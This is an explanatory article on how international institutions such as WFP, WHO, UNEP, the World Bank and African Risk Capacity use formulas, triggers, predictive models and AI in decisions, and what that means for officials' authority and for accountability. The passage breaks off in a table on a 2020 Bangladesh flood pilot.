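# Algorithmic decision-making and the human decision-maker in global governance

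## What does it mean for an algorithm to take part in an international decision?

Algorithmic decision-making in global governance is the use of algorithms to make decisions that take effect across borders, or to help people make them. An algorithm is any fixed or learned procedure that turns data into an output such as a score, a ranking, an alert or a text. It can be an AI system, a statistical model, a formula or even a points table on paper. Global governance is how states, international organisations and the bodies they work with make and apply rules and decisions across borders. International organisations are bodies that states set up under international law, such as the United Nations, the World Bank or the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. These institutions use algorithms to release money, choose who receives aid, screen travellers, watch for crises and prepare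 documents.

It is still unclear whether these tools weaken the people formally in charge, who gains influence in their place, and who is accountable when a decision does harm. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute warned in October 2026 that AI was starting to crowd out human judgment. The warning concerned national armed forces, not international institutions.

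### The chain of delegation

An international organisation acts on authority that states lend it. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, which the principal can take back. In the usual chain of delegation, member states agree on a mandate and pay for it. A governing body, in which some or all of them sit, approves policy and budgets. The secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) applies the policy, and field offices and outside partners carry it out. At the International Organization for Migration (IOM), for example, the governing body is the Council, which IOM describes as its highest authority.

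WFP has a longer chain of authority. The UN and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) founded it jointly, so the UN General Assembly and FAO's conference of member states both give it broad guidance. An Executive Board of 36 states sits below them. According to WFP's *Delegates’ Handbook* (2025), the Board approves a four-year strategic plan, reviews and approves programmes and their budgets, and holds the Executive Director to account for running them. The Executive Director heads the secretariat and may delegate authority to other officials.

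The states on the Board make high-level decisions. WFP put 28 country strategic plans and a three-year management plan on the Board's agenda for 2026. Delegates receive a summary and a draft decision for each item requiring a decision, and they can discuss the draft beforehand and amend it in the session. WFP's *General Regulations, General Rules, Financial Regulations, Rules of Procedure* (2022) requires a programme to define the kind of aid, the people it is for, the places and the expected results, so the programme describes a group of people without naming them. According to WFP, the Board has delegated the approval of limited emergency operations to the Executive Director, who needs the agreement of FAO's head only when an operation exceeds 50 million dollars.

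The regulations give the recipient country primary responsibility for carrying out programmes, under the Executive Director's supervision. World Vision, itself a partner, says that 927 non-governmental organisations worked with WFP in 2024 and that they delivered nearly two-thirds of its assistance on the ground, alone or jointly with WFP.

An algorithm that picks households changes the work of field officers, charities and village committees. It does not directly take any decisions away from the diplomats on the Board, who never picked households. An algorithm that drafts the country plan would matter much more to the diplomats.

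Each link in the chain leaves some room for judgement, which Hawkins and colleagues divide into discretion and autonomy. Discretion is the room a principal grants on purpose, by naming a goal and leaving the method open, while autonomy is whatever room the agent has left once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, had discretion over which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. The distinction matters for algorithms because headquarters can use a formula to narrow a field office's discretion deliberately, so an official with less discretion than before may be working as headquarters intended.

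### Where an algorithm can enter

A decision usually involves several steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, divide the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. For a public institution, it helps to add two more steps, because someone has to set the criteria before anyone can apply them, and someone should review the results afterwards. Here is how these six steps apply to a food aid programme.

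| Stage | What people do | What an algorithm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | See that a harvest is failing | Watch rainfall and prices, and send an alert |
| Gathering facts | Survey households and markets | Estimate crop losses from satellite images |
| Setting criteria | Decide what counts as need | Find which household traits go with hunger in past surveys |
| Choosing | Settle who gets aid and how much | Score and rank households |
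| Carrying out | Deliver food or cash | Send payments to the accounts on a list |
| Reviewing | Check results and hear complaints | Flag odd payments, sort complaints by topic |

An algorithm used at an early stage can affect every stage after it. If an alert system covers drought but not floods, an official who later chooses freely from the alert list cannot choose flooded districts, because they are not on it. Counting the people involved in that choice would not reveal this. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation replaces some of people's work, changes the rest, and can create new coordination work. A field officer who used to interview families, for example, may now spend her days correcting records.

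### Formulas, triggers, predictions and texts

Four types of algorithm come up again and again in international institutions, and they leave human judgement in different places.

A fixed formula applies weights that people chose. Suppose a household gets 2 points for each child under five, 3 for each member with a disability and 4 if no adult earns a wage. A family with two children under five and no wage-earning adult scores 2 × 2 + 4 = 8. Anyone with the formula and the family's details can check the score, see which weights produced it and challenge them.

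A trigger is a threshold that people set in advance and that releases money or action when the data cross it. For example, a trigger might release a payment if rainfall from October to December falls below 60 percent of the average. The people who agreed on the 60 percent made the judgement, perhaps years before the drought. The number a trigger depends on can come from a formula or a predictive model.

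A predictive model learns its weights from data. A common kind in aid work is the proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things that are easier to observe than income. Staff first survey a sample of households in detail. They then fit an equation such as

predicted spending = b₀ + b₁ × (household size) + b₂ × (rooms in the house) + b₃ × (years of schooling) + …

choosing the b's so that the predictions come as close as possible to what the sample households really spend. Finally they apply the equation to everyone else and draw a cut-off line. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the line, but nobody chooses the b's one by one. The equation describes what tends to be true of households with the same traits, so it can be right on average and badly wrong about a particular family. If the error leaves out a family that qualifies for aid, it is an exclusion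 error.

A generative model produces new text or images in response to instructions. It might summarise 400 pages of comments from governments or draft a decision for a board. With no single number to check, a reader has to go back to the original comments to find out what the summary left out.

*Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) recounts that Norway was already calculating housing benefits by fully automated legal decision-making in 1972. Langford argues that public administration is a kind of technology, made of rules, procedures and institutions as well as people, and that critics of automation risk romanticising the humane official whom the machine supposedly displaced. Human decisions are also a "black box", with bias, laziness and error inside. This is a good reason to compare an algorithm with the officials and rules it replaced rather than with an ideal official. The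 four types are still not interchangeable, because hardly anyone can recompute the output of a large learned model by hand, as a clerk in 1972 could with a housing benefit.

Systems also differ in how their output is used. In an automated decision, the result takes effect without a person reviewing it or intervening (the UN Secretariat, among others, defines the term in its own rules). In decision support, a person is supposed to weigh the output before deciding. Any of the four types can be used either way. For example, a ranking of households is decision support if an officer reviews it, and an automated decision if it goes straight to the payment system.

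Institutions often describe decision support as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output, or can change it, before it takes effect. How much that person contributes is an empirical question, because people tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias).

### Four things that "weakening" could mean

The claim that algorithms weaken human decision-makers runs together at least four different losses:

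- loss of formal authority, the legal power to make the decision;
- loss of discretion, the room to choose among lawful options in a particular case;
- loss of influence over the outcome;
- loss of the knowledge needed to disagree.

In a hypothetical case, a field officer for a food agency works in a district where 4,000 households have registered for aid, but the money covers only 1,500. A predictive model, fitted to a survey of 600 households, has ranked all 4,000 from poorest to least poor. The officer receives the ranked list to sign.

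She has kept all her formal authority, because the list takes effect only when she signs it. She would lose that authority if the payment system sent cash to the top 1,500 automatically, or if a new rule had headquarters sign the list instead.

She has less discretion than before, however. Last year she could move households on or off the list after talking to the village committee, but this year she can change at most 30 names, 2 percent of the total, and must give a written reason for each. Headquarters may have had good reason for the limit. In an evaluation of how it selects recipients, WFP (2026) found cases in which community consultations lacked safeguards against capture by local elites. An officer who defers to a committee in such a case could end up favoring its members' relatives.

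Now suppose the instructions set no limit, and she changes five names. The model chose the other 1,495. This doesn't show that she has almost no influence over the outcome, because she may have checked the list carefully and agreed with the rest. To determine her influence, we would need to know how different the list would be if she had never read it, or if she had drawn it up herself.

How much influence an officer can lose to a model also depends on how much she had before it arrived, and at WFP that was already limited. In the same evaluation, WFP found that donors' conditions and host governments' positions already constrained its choices about whom to assist. Once staff had fixed the number of recipients, they set budgets and signed contracts around it, and kept little or nothing in reserve for people whose appeals were justified.

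Finally, the algorithm affects what the officer knows. A widow at number 1,640 comes to the office and explains that her son, who used to send money home, died in the spring. The officer can see the widow's rank and score, but not whether the model counts money from relatives, how heavily it weighs that money, or whether the survey data predate the death. She is allowed to move the widow up, and doing so would change who gets food. But she would be guessing, and the household she pushes off the list might be poorer. If the agency also stops visiting families because the model now ranks them, next year's officer will have even less information to check the ranking against.

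The model may equally have added to what the officer knows. She cannot visit 4,000 households in a week, and the ranking could point her to a family that the village committee had overlooked. It is hard to say whether the list is more accurate than the committee, because WFP does not systematically collect data on exclusion errors and lacks systematic evidence on how its data-driven and community-based methods compare. She is therefore short of the information she needs to decide whether to trust the model or overrule it.

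Similar losses can happen at the top of the chain. A delegate might vote on a draft decision after reading a summary written by a generative model. The delegate is still free to vote however the government at home wishes. But if the summary omits the one point that government would have objected to, the delegate lacks the knowledge needed to disagree and probably won't notice.

### Accountability

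The widow at number 1,640 wants someone to answer for the list, and has little reason to care which official lost what. The standard account of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

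Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who think the actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is merely volunteering information. He interprets consequences broadly, to include public embarrassment as well as fines or a resignation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure.

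The definition excludes transparency and consultation, which are often mistaken for accountability. An agency that publishes its model gives a forum information it can use, but if no forum takes it up, nobody has had to answer for anything. Consultation happens before the decision, whereas accountability comes after it. Asking the village what the criteria should be may well produce better criteria, but it still gives the widow nobody to question about her rank. An algorithm also cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, because a person or organisation has to do the explaining.

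WFP's Executive Director answers to its Board, which answers to member states, the UN and the FAO Conference. WFP is much less accountable to the people on its lists and those no longer on them. Its evaluation found that community feedback channels rarely work as effective appeals. An accountability gap exists when someone suffers harm and no forum can make any person or body explain it or put it right.

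This gap is a separate problem from the weakening of officials, and one can shrink while the other grows. Headquarters could take away all of the field officer's discretion but publish the formula, hear every complaint and correct its mistakes. The widow would then be better off even though the officer had less power. Headquarters could also let the officer sign off on decisions with full discretion, but leave her to take the blame for a ranking she has no way to explain.

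## What do international institutions use algorithms for, and how widely?

The closest available thing to a full count of algorithms in international institutions is a yearly inventory of AI projects in the UN system. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, compiles it from other UN bodies' submissions. For 2024, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists 729 projects from 53 bodies, up from 406 projects the year before. ITU and two other agencies have since built a searchable website based on the inventory. By March 2026, the website listed more than 800 projects, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026).

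### What the counts include

An entry in ITU's inventory can be a project, an initiative, an event or a process, so the total of 800 is not a count of algorithms and may include conferences about AI as well as software. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024) lists reports among the most common outputs, along with apps, dashboards and chatbots. Seven bodies sent no update for that edition, so ITU kept their old entries. The edition gives 408 projects for 2023, while ITU's later documents give 406. ITU warns that the inventory is not exhaustive and attributes some of the variation between years to staff changes and uneven reporting. Some of the growth in 2024 also came from six bodies that contributed for the first time.

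A second UN catalogue distinguishes uses of AI from other work related to it. For the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), a task force merged ITU's inventory with several others, removed the duplicates and counted 716 projects. About half of these, 363, are use cases, meaning that someone applies AI to a task or plans to. The task force classed the other 353 as activities and initiatives, in which people write about AI, meet about it, teach it or help others with it. These include 95 reports and studies, 88 communities and meetings, 48 courses and 43 sets of standards or principles.

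The task force sorted the use cases by the kind of data they process. The last column of the table shows where each example falls among the decision steps described earlier.

| Kind of data | Use cases | Example | Where it enters a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and documents | 175 | The International Finance Corporation's MALENA, which extracts environmental and social information from documents | Gathering facts |
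| Several kinds together | 84 | UNICEF's digital textbooks with sign-language video and audio | Carrying out |
| Numbers | 44 | The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, which predicts the movements of displaced people | Noticing a problem |
| Maps and satellite images | 43 | WFP's SKAI, which assesses damage after disasters | Gathering facts |
| Speech, photographs and video | 17 | The World Intellectual Property Organization's transcription of meetings | Keeping the record |

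The task force also recorded that 239 use cases serve programme work, such as climate or nutrition, and 124 serve office functions, such as finance and personnel. It did not record how many make decisions. None of the examples it describes for text, numbers or maps makes a decision on its own. The closest is probably a UNICEF pilot that flags suspicious payments in cash programmes for someone to check.

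Agencies' own showcases are similarly mixed. Digital Watch's *AI in practice across the UN system* describes eight projects that UN bodies presented at an AI Expo. They include guidance on children's rights, a drive to train staff and spread the use of AI, and a set of AI agents at IOM that research donors so that staff can fit their proposals to what donors want. The IOM tool makes no decisions, but it could well affect which projects IOM puts forward.

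The inventories can also miss algorithms with much larger effects. A points table or a rainfall threshold is not AI, so the inventories can leave out a formula that releases millions of dollars even though they can include a webinar about chatbots. They also don't give more space to the tools that matter most. In the 2024 edition, WFP and the World Health Organization (WHO) together take up about 13 of the 500 pages, while the World Bank takes up more than 50.

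Much of this software is used before a decision, to detect problems and gather facts. Officials keep all their formal authority, but the software changes what they know when they exercise it. Three systems, covering disease, hunger and methane, have enough of a public record to trace the process from the data to the person who receives the output.

### Scanning the news for outbreaks

WHO runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which collects news reports, social media posts, official web pages and the output of other monitoring systems, and sorts them by disease, symptom, place and language. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. When researchers evaluated the system in 2023, it relied on keywords to sort material into categories. A second version, with more AI and a multilingual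 interface, reached users in September 2025. WHO developed this version with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and a private vendor, Adappt.ai, according to a newsletter for users (EIOS, 2025).

Officials see a "board", a saved set of filters with a list of articles that match them. People, rather than EIOS, judge whether an outbreak is real and whether it matters to the country. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed South Korea's disease control agency from June to October 2023, when its EIOS board collected 99,945 items. Eight trained staff compared incoming items with a list of criteria, such as an unusual event or a cluster of deaths, and kept 2,844 as signals. They then cross-checked the signals against press releases, official statements and letters from embassies, which left 425 events that might threaten South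 Korea. The agency decided at a weekly meeting which of these to pass on, and shared 35 with its own divisions and 96 externally.

Eight of the events appeared on the Korean board before WHO posted them on its official sites, on average 20 days earlier. The gap was 38 days for diphtheria in Guinea. WHO may have known about these outbreaks long before it posted them, so the board did not necessarily pick them up before WHO did.

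In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of sources matters in Germany. For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator screened a board with more than 1,000 sources alongside the public health institute's team, whose board had 56. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | Team's board | Wider board |
|---|---|---|
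| Sources | 56 | More than 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals caught on the day, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |

The wider board would have given the team more than 34,000 extra articles to go through, for one more signal and a gain of about half a day. The team's own board caught 75 percent of the signals, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 signals, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 53 to 88 percent. It is probably also too high, because the 20 signals are the ones the team reported, so a threat that nobody spotted does not count as a miss.

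Both evaluations predate the new version. They describe a tool that collects and sorts information for people to judge. That judgment was uneven. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues note that whether the team picked up a signal sometimes depended on who was on duty.

### Estimating hunger without a survey

WFP's HungerMap LIVE is a public map of hunger. One of its main measures is the share of people who do not eat enough, which WFP calculates from a Food Consumption Score. Interviewers ask how often a household ate each of several food groups in the past seven days. WFP uses the score to class the household's diet as poor, borderline or acceptable, and counts the first two as insufficient.

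Where WFP has survey data that it updates daily, the map can use that data. Elsewhere, according to WFP's *About HungerMapLIVE*, a predictive model estimates the current figure, called a nowcast, for each province or similar area. Workshop slides published by JRC list nowcasts in 56 countries and a five-country pilot of forecasts 30, 60 and 90 days ahead. WFP relaunched the platform in April 2026 and now offers AI-assisted forecasts for 16 countries that it classes as hunger hotspots.

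Nutrition Cluster's *HungerMap LIVE* (2021) sets out the inputs of the nowcast as it stood that year:

- the latest survey result, if there is one
- deaths in conflict per inhabitant
- rainfall and vegetation
- changes in cereal prices, and inflation
- national income and the brightness of lights at night
- undernourishment
- location and month

The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree splits areas by conditions such as whether cereal prices rose by more than a certain amount, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum is the estimate, for example that 42 percent of people in a province do not eat enough.

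WFP's analysts cross-validated the model by training it on part of the survey data and comparing its estimates with the rest. This is a sensible test, but it can only cover places with surveys, and WFP uses the nowcast in places without them. Forecasting has a related problem. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023), which used WFP's monitoring data, notes that its examples were skewed towards periods of small change. A model trained on them learns from few of the sudden collapses that an early warning is supposed to catch.

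When the estimate rises, WFP is meant to order a quick survey, by phone or face to face, and ask analysts in the country what is happening. The nowcast therefore mainly helps WFP decide where to investigate. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary survey, but a false reassurance is worse because it could leave a real problem uninvestigated.

Outsiders can check some of this work. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026) tested another kind of model for Nigeria and Chad, with help from WFP's forecasting unit. Its code is public, and anyone can download part of the underlying data from WFP. The processed datasets are available only on request and with WFP's permission.

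Famine findings come from a very different process, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Analysts from government, UN agencies and charities assess the evidence on diets, malnutrition and deaths, and must agree on which of five phases an area is in. Famine, the fifth phase, requires that at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children have acute malnutrition, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. A committee of independent experts then reviews the finding.

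The nowcast estimates food consumption and how much people resort to measures such as skipping meals. It does not cover child malnutrition or deaths, so even an accurate nowcast could not establish a famine. The relaunched map draws on IPC results and the work of more than 300 analysts as well as the nowcast, according to UN Geneva's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026).

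IPC analysts can explain their classifications, which is an advantage regardless of accuracy. A government or charity that disputes one can ask why they gave little weight to a particular survey. WFP's modellers can explain how they built the nowcast, but it is harder to explain why it gave one province 42 percent, because that figure combines the results of a great many decision trees. But the IPC's consensus process takes time and needs data that are hard to collect in a war, and a group that must agree may settle on the cautious answer. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) cites research on how official estimates undercount acute hunger. An undercount matters a great deal in the most severe phase, where WFP puts the number of people at 1.4 million in 2025, up from 85,000 in 2019.

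### Spotting methane from space

Methane causes about a third of today's global warming, and large leaks from oil and gas sites are often cheap to repair. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023 to find these leaks. The number of satellites supplying its images had grown from more than a dozen to 30 by August 2026. AI searches the images for plumes, and UNEP combines the results with the work of its scientists. A UNEP official told UN News, in a story carried by allAfrica (2026), that AI detects leaks 12 to 15 times faster than people, and more accurately.

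The output is a notice to the government and the company concerned, within 15 days of the satellite's observation. UNEP can't order anyone to repair anything. What should happen next is the subject of IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy:

1. An official takes charge of the notice and rates its urgency.
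2. The official informs the company that probably runs the site.
3. The company finds the source and either fixes it or makes a plan to.
4. The official checks the company's answer.
5. The government records the event and reports back to UNEP.

The IEA suggests 30 days for all five steps in the most urgent cases and 90 in the least urgent. None of this is binding. The IEA advises governments to give the responsible officials clear legal power to make companies respond, because a satellite notice is of little use if the company can ignore the official who receives it.

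Most notices get no answer. The response rate rose from 1 percent to 12 percent in the year to October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). By June 2026 it was 13 percent, according to UNEP (2026), which also announced a target of 80 percent by 2030. UNEP counts a response when someone has investigated the alert and sent information back, even if the leak has not been repaired. By then it had verified just over 40 cases of mitigation in ten countries. One was in Algeria, where an alert led to the repair of a leak that had gone on for decades and had the near-term warming effect of half a million cars.

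By August 2026 UNEP had issued 7,500 methane alerts and counted 42 mitigation actions. Because a single leaking site can set off many alerts, the ratio of actions to alerts, about half a percent, understates the share of leaking sites that were fixed. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) counts by site. It reports more than 1,500 oil and gas sources, with feedback on more than 170 (roughly 11 percent) and nearly 25 effectively fixed (under 2 percent).

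Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work on the system, also think the low number of repairs often has an innocent explanation. The feedback so far suggests that most plumes come from short, permitted events, such as planned releases, and that some repairs take months or years. This may be right, but the feedback is self-reported by governments and companies and covers only a small minority of sources.

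### Does control over alerts amount to control over the agenda?

If alert systems controlled officials' agenda, we would expect officials to act on the matters the alerts flag and overlook the rest.

Officials do not act on everything they receive. UNEP hears of no action on most methane alerts, and its executive director has urged governments to respond to them, "not file them away", as quoted in Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*. In Germany, the public health team reported 223 signals from EIOS and other sources between February and August 2023. Only 27 came up at the weekly teleconference where national and state authorities discuss outbreaks. Nine other international signals reached the teleconference without passing through the team. Asked whether signals from EIOS lead to public health action, two of the team's six officers agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral, partly because they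 had different ideas of what counts as action. After its own assessment, the South Korean agency decided that five events WHO had posted did not count as events.

Other alerts have led to results. An official of the World Organisation for Animal Health, quoted by WHO, credits EIOS with roughly 10 to 15 percent of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. The quote is a testimonial on the system's own website, so it deserves some caution, but it describes alerts that end up in the official record. An alert also led to the repair of the Algerian leak, which had gone on for decades.

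There is stronger evidence that some information never reaches the official. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues checked the 56 sources on the German board and found that only 35 were active. EIOS had marked five as inactive. The other 16 had delivered no articles but were not marked, and nobody was routinely checking. In South Korea, Kim and colleagues found few or no events in parts of Africa and East Asia, and suspect that the cause is weak local surveillance or the languages that EIOS covers. UNEP's satellites had detected plumes from coal mines and waste sites for years, in a dataset of more than 20,000 plumes across all sectors, but UNEP sent notices only about oil and gas until 2026.

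The people who run alert systems seem to have little power to make officials act, and somewhat more power to leave something out. In the German and UNEP cases, people rather than a model decided what to leave out. A team chose the 56 sources, and UNEP chose the sector. This could change as AI does more of the sorting in EIOS, because an article that a learned model ranks too low is harder to notice than a source that has stopped supplying articles.

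An omission also matters less when officials have other sources. Before EIOS, staff searched websites by hand and surely missed things too. The German team kept reading restricted channels, such as the European Union's early warning system, and found four of its 20 signals there. Neither board showed those four, so an agency that had dropped the channels to save time would have missed them. Similarly, officials who have a hunger nowcast for a province but no survey have nothing to check the estimate against.

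All three systems leave the recipient free to do nothing. Some institutions have removed that option by connecting the data directly to a payment.

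## Who decides when money is released by a formula or a trigger?

The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, has used a formula to divide money among them since 1991. The formula involves no AI and is short enough to fit in one spreadsheet cell. IDA has $100 billion for 78 countries for the three years to June 2028. The formula-based system accounts for $58.1 billion of that, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026).

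### How IDA divides its money

The International Development Association's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) sets out the version now in force. Each country gets a weight:

weight = (performance rating)^3 × population × (income per head)^(−0.125)

The larger a country's weight relative to the others, the more it receives, on top of a flat minimum of about $20 million a year. The performance rating is itself a weighted sum:

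rating = 0.24 × (economic, structural and social policies) + 0.68 × (public sector management and institutions) + 0.08 × (state of the country's IDA projects)

If a country's rating rises by 10 percent, from 3.0 to 3.3, its weight rises by about 33 percent (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331).

| Change in one country | Effect on its weight |
|---|---|
| Overall rating rises from 3.0 to 3.3 | +33% |
| Population doubles | +100% |
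| Income per head halves | +9% |
| Rating for quality of public administration rises by one point (overall rating 3.0 before) | +14% |
| Rating for trade policy rises by one point (overall rating 3.0 before) | +2 to 3% |

World Bank staff's opinion of a country's public administration can therefore affect its funding more than a halving of its income would. The Bank's country teams rate 16 aspects of policy, using the same questions and guidance for every country, and a Bank-wide review then checks the ratings for consistency. IDA publishes the ratings, so a finance ministry can recalculate its country's allocation and see which rating lowered it.

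The exponent matters even more than the ratings. From 2009 to 2014 it was 5, so a country rated 4.0 had more than ten times the weight of a country of the same size and income rated 2.5. IDA then lowered the exponent to 4 and later to 3, to direct more money to the poorest countries. With the same ratings, the first country now has about four times the weight of the second.

The rules also contain many exceptions. Countries that can also borrow substantially from the Bank's main lending arm face a cap of 7 percent of the money for country allocations. A country in intense conflict can receive what a rating of 2.5 would earn, even if its real rating is lower. For a country rated 2.0, this nearly doubles the weight. A country at risk of conflict can get up to 75 percent on top of its formula amount. Counts of conflict deaths help determine which countries qualify, but staff can also argue from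 other evidence, and the Board discusses each case. Staff can move unused money to other countries, usually in the last year of a funding round.

The share of IDA's money allocated by the formula has fallen from 91.5 percent in the round that began in 2008 to 58.1 percent now, because IDA has added the conflict top-ups and separate funds for crises, regional projects and private investment.

The states that negotiate each three-year round therefore control the formula, while staff control its main input. The executive directors, who represent member states on the Board, approve the rules and the individual projects. They learn each country's allocation only after the financial year has ended, so they have no chance to bargain over it. The Board's evaluators are now checking whether the money follows performance and need as intended, but they will not test whether allocating it this way does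 more good.

### An Ebola outbreak in the wrong number of countries

IDA's formula calculates allocations every year, but a trigger releases no money until the data cross a threshold, so an error in setting the threshold can go unnoticed until a disaster.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility wrote a trigger into its contract with investors, who bought bonds and collected interest. If an outbreak met the conditions, the investors would lose some of their money and poor countries would receive it. Artemis (2018), a trade publication, reported that the facility had $425 million of insurance, including $320 million in bonds. The Ebola coverage consisted of $95 million in bonds and $55 million in other insurance, according to Strohecker, writing for Reuters.

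Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The first threshold for a payout was 250 confirmed deaths, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths*. The outbreak passed that threshold, but nothing was paid because the disease also had to spread to another country, as Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger* explained. The initial payout would have been $28.5 million. The Bank's head of structured finance, Michael Bennett, told Reuters that the bonds required "a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country". By the time GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, the outbreak had caused 2,169 deaths and the insurance still had not paid.

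The facility required spread between countries because it was meant for epidemics that cross borders. Its designers also needed a trigger that worked for diseases as different as flu and Ebola, as Artemis pointed out in defence of the condition. Spread between countries is a sensible sign of danger for flu, but the condition excluded an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people.

The automatic part of the facility did not pay out for Ebola, but people could also approve grants case by case from its cash window. The window gave DR Congo $12 million and then another $20 million for its Ebola response, according to Artemis' *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response*.

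COVID-19 met the conditions, and the insurance paid $195.84 million. By then, the countries eligible for IDA money had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total, according to the World Bank (2020). This implies about 750,000 cases worldwide. The payment came late in the global spread of the disease, though fairly early for the countries that received it. People took over again once the trigger released the money, with a steering body dividing it among 64 countries. The last transfers went through by the end of September 2020.

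The facility closed in April 2021. When Ebola struck DR Congo and Uganda in 2026, the World Bank's support included a new $10 million grant, a laboratory it had helped set up in the outbreak zone, and an emergency centre in Kinshasa it had paid to restore four years earlier (World Bank, 2026).

### The maize that Malawi no longer grew

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, offers governments drought insurance through an affiliated company. The company pays on the results of a model called Africa RiskView, which works in four steps:

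1. It uses satellite data on rainfall to estimate whether a reference crop got enough water.
2. It combines any shortfall with stored data on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affects.
3. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.
4. If the cost exceeds the threshold in the policy, the government receives a share of the excess, up to a limit.

Malawi paid $4.7 million for insurance in the 2015–16 season. The policy would pay out only if the model's estimates exceeded 1.39 million people affected and $58.58 million in costs, up to a maximum of $30 million. These figures come from *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves 2017), written for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance.

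In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. In May the government, with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, all in two central districts, although the south was the worst hit. The model ignored rising food prices and the previous year's bad harvest, so the two totals do not measure quite the same thing, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than 300 to one.

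The main cause was an incorrect maize variety in the model. Malawi had customised the model with the insurer's help, and it was set to maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, which has less time to recover if a dry spell comes at the wrong moment. African Risk Capacity (2016) found this through household surveys and fieldwork with Malawian researchers. Its satellite rainfall data had agreed with readings on the ground. Correcting the maize variety raised the model's estimate to 2 million people. The insurer then issued an amended policy and agreed to pay $8.1 million.

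The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the president declared the emergency, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*. It covered about 2 percent of the $395 million the government needed for its response.

Accounts differ on how people overturned the first result. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that the agency had refused a review and that the government then had to take its case to the agency's board. Others told him that the World Bank had pressed for a payment to protect the reputation of climate insurance. The agency denied any negotiation and said it had only corrected the crop, but it confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. The override therefore depended on enough pressure from the government, the press and charities.

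Afterwards the agency added more human checks. African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) describes a checklist for the data, tests of how much the result changes when an input changes, and a review committee of outside experts for each country. The agency also planned to bring farmer groups, universities and charities into the teams that customise the model. These measures are sensible, but they all apply before a drought, and the plan includes no appeal for a government that believes the model has missed one.

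An evaluation published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign and development ministry, found considerable distrust of the model in Malawi and Kenya. It also found that governments had too little time to adapt the model before signing a policy, although the model's fit had improved a great deal over two or three years in all three countries the evaluation studied. But in its first season, the insurance paid Mauritania, Niger and Senegal $26 million for $8 million in premiums.

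Malawi had a similar problem with an earlier scheme. According to Reeves, that scheme used a drought index averaged over the whole country. It never paid out, because whenever one region was dry, good rain elsewhere kept the average above the payout threshold.

### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

Anticipatory action is aid released on the basis of a forecast, before a disaster does its worst damage. The agencies agree beforehand on the trigger, the plan and the funding. In July 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund paid for a large pilot along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, and the World Food Programme sent the cash. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds and dates.

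| Date in July 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Forecasts gave more than a 50 percent chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. WFP chose target areas and began phoning households. |
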